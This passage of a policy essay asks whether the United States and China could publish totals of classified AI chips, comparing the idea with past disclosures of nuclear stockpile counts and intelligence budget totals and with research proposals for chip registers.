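The total in a warhead or chip declaration depends on how it defines what is counted. The 3,748 warheads do not include about 2,000 that the military had retired but not yet dismantled. A vaguely worded chip declaration could leave out a similarly large group, such as spare servers.

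The policy has also changed repeatedly, sometimes within one administration. The first Trump administration released the stockpile total for 2017, then stopped and later refused a request for the 2020 figure, according to FAS's *Trump Administration Again Refuses To Disclose Nuclear Weapons Stockpile Size*. The Biden administration resumed publication in 2021 but then rejected further requests, according to FAS's *While Advocating Nuclear Transparency Abroad, Biden Administration Limits It At Home*. It released new figures in 2024.

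America's main rivals did not follow its example either. Britain and France released more information about their arsenals after 2010, but Russia and China had not done so by the time of FAS's *Pentagon Slams Door On Nuclear Weapons Stockpile Transparency*, written during Trump's first term. If the United States declared its classified chips voluntarily, China might not respond, and the next president could stop. An agreement that required both countries to exchange figures on the same day would avoid one-sided disclosure and make it less likely that the next president would stop.

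### The intelligence budget

When a law requires disclosure, the government can respond by releasing only a total, as it did with the intelligence budget. It first released a current total in October 1997, after a lawsuit. The Director of Central Intelligence's *DCI Statement on FY97 Intelligence Budget* (1997) gave the figure as $26.6 billion and ruled out releasing anything more detailed. Officials would consider publishing later totals only after checking whether they could cause harm "by showing trends over time."

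Tenet released the 1998 intelligence spending total of $26.7 billion because it had risen by less than 0.4%, but he refused to release a third total. He had warned in *Declaration of George J. Tenet* (1998), a statement he later replaced, that repeated disclosures would help rivals test their estimates of where the government hid intelligence spending. A judge deferred to him, finding that a third consecutive total would give adversaries "too much trend information," according to a later court filing published by FAS.

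Congress overrode this objection in 2007. Following a recommendation by the September 11 commission, it required the director of national intelligence to publish the National Intelligence Program's total budget within 30 days of the end of each fiscal year, according to the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI). In *DNI Releases Appropriated Budget Figure For 2025 National Intelligence Program* (2025), ODNI put the 2025 total at $73.3 billion and again declined to release other classified figures. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* says defense secretaries have also disclosed a separate total for military intelligence for each year since 2007, though no law requires it.

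The published figures now show much larger changes than the one Tenet considered safe. The request for the National Intelligence Program rose about 12%, from $73.4 billion for fiscal 2025 to $81.9 billion for fiscal 2026, yet the government still keeps the detailed figures secret. This is good evidence that a country can publish a single total for many years without having to reveal the breakdown.

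But a budget total reveals less than a chip total would. The $73.3 billion pays for many different things, so it shows little about any one capability, while a count of accelerators measures a single capability directly. The budget total is also easier to trust, because committees in Congress see the classified details and would know if the published figure were false. A foreign government would have no such access to American chip records, and it would have more at stake, because it might limit its own computing based on the American figure.

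### Positions on record

Neither the United States nor China appears to have said publicly whether it would declare its classified accelerators. In September, the two governments agreed to hold AI talks and open a communication channel. Their statements on the agreement, quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), are nearly identical, except that the American one calls the technology "super intelligence." ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026) reported that the two countries would also speed up work on military crisis communications. None of these commitments requires either side to disclose how many chips it has.

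The chip industry's objections to the Chip Security Act concern the tracking of exported chips, so they are weak evidence of what companies would think of declaring their total classified capacity. The views of the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies would matter as much as those of the cloud companies, because these customers could classify the figure.

Researchers have gone further than governments. Scher and colleagues want a register of sites, with less intrusive inspections of sensitive ones. Harack and colleagues look for ways to check secret military uses without exposing their contents. Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals for international agreements and found that seven included a register of chip locations. Their comparison has no category for a separate military or classified total.
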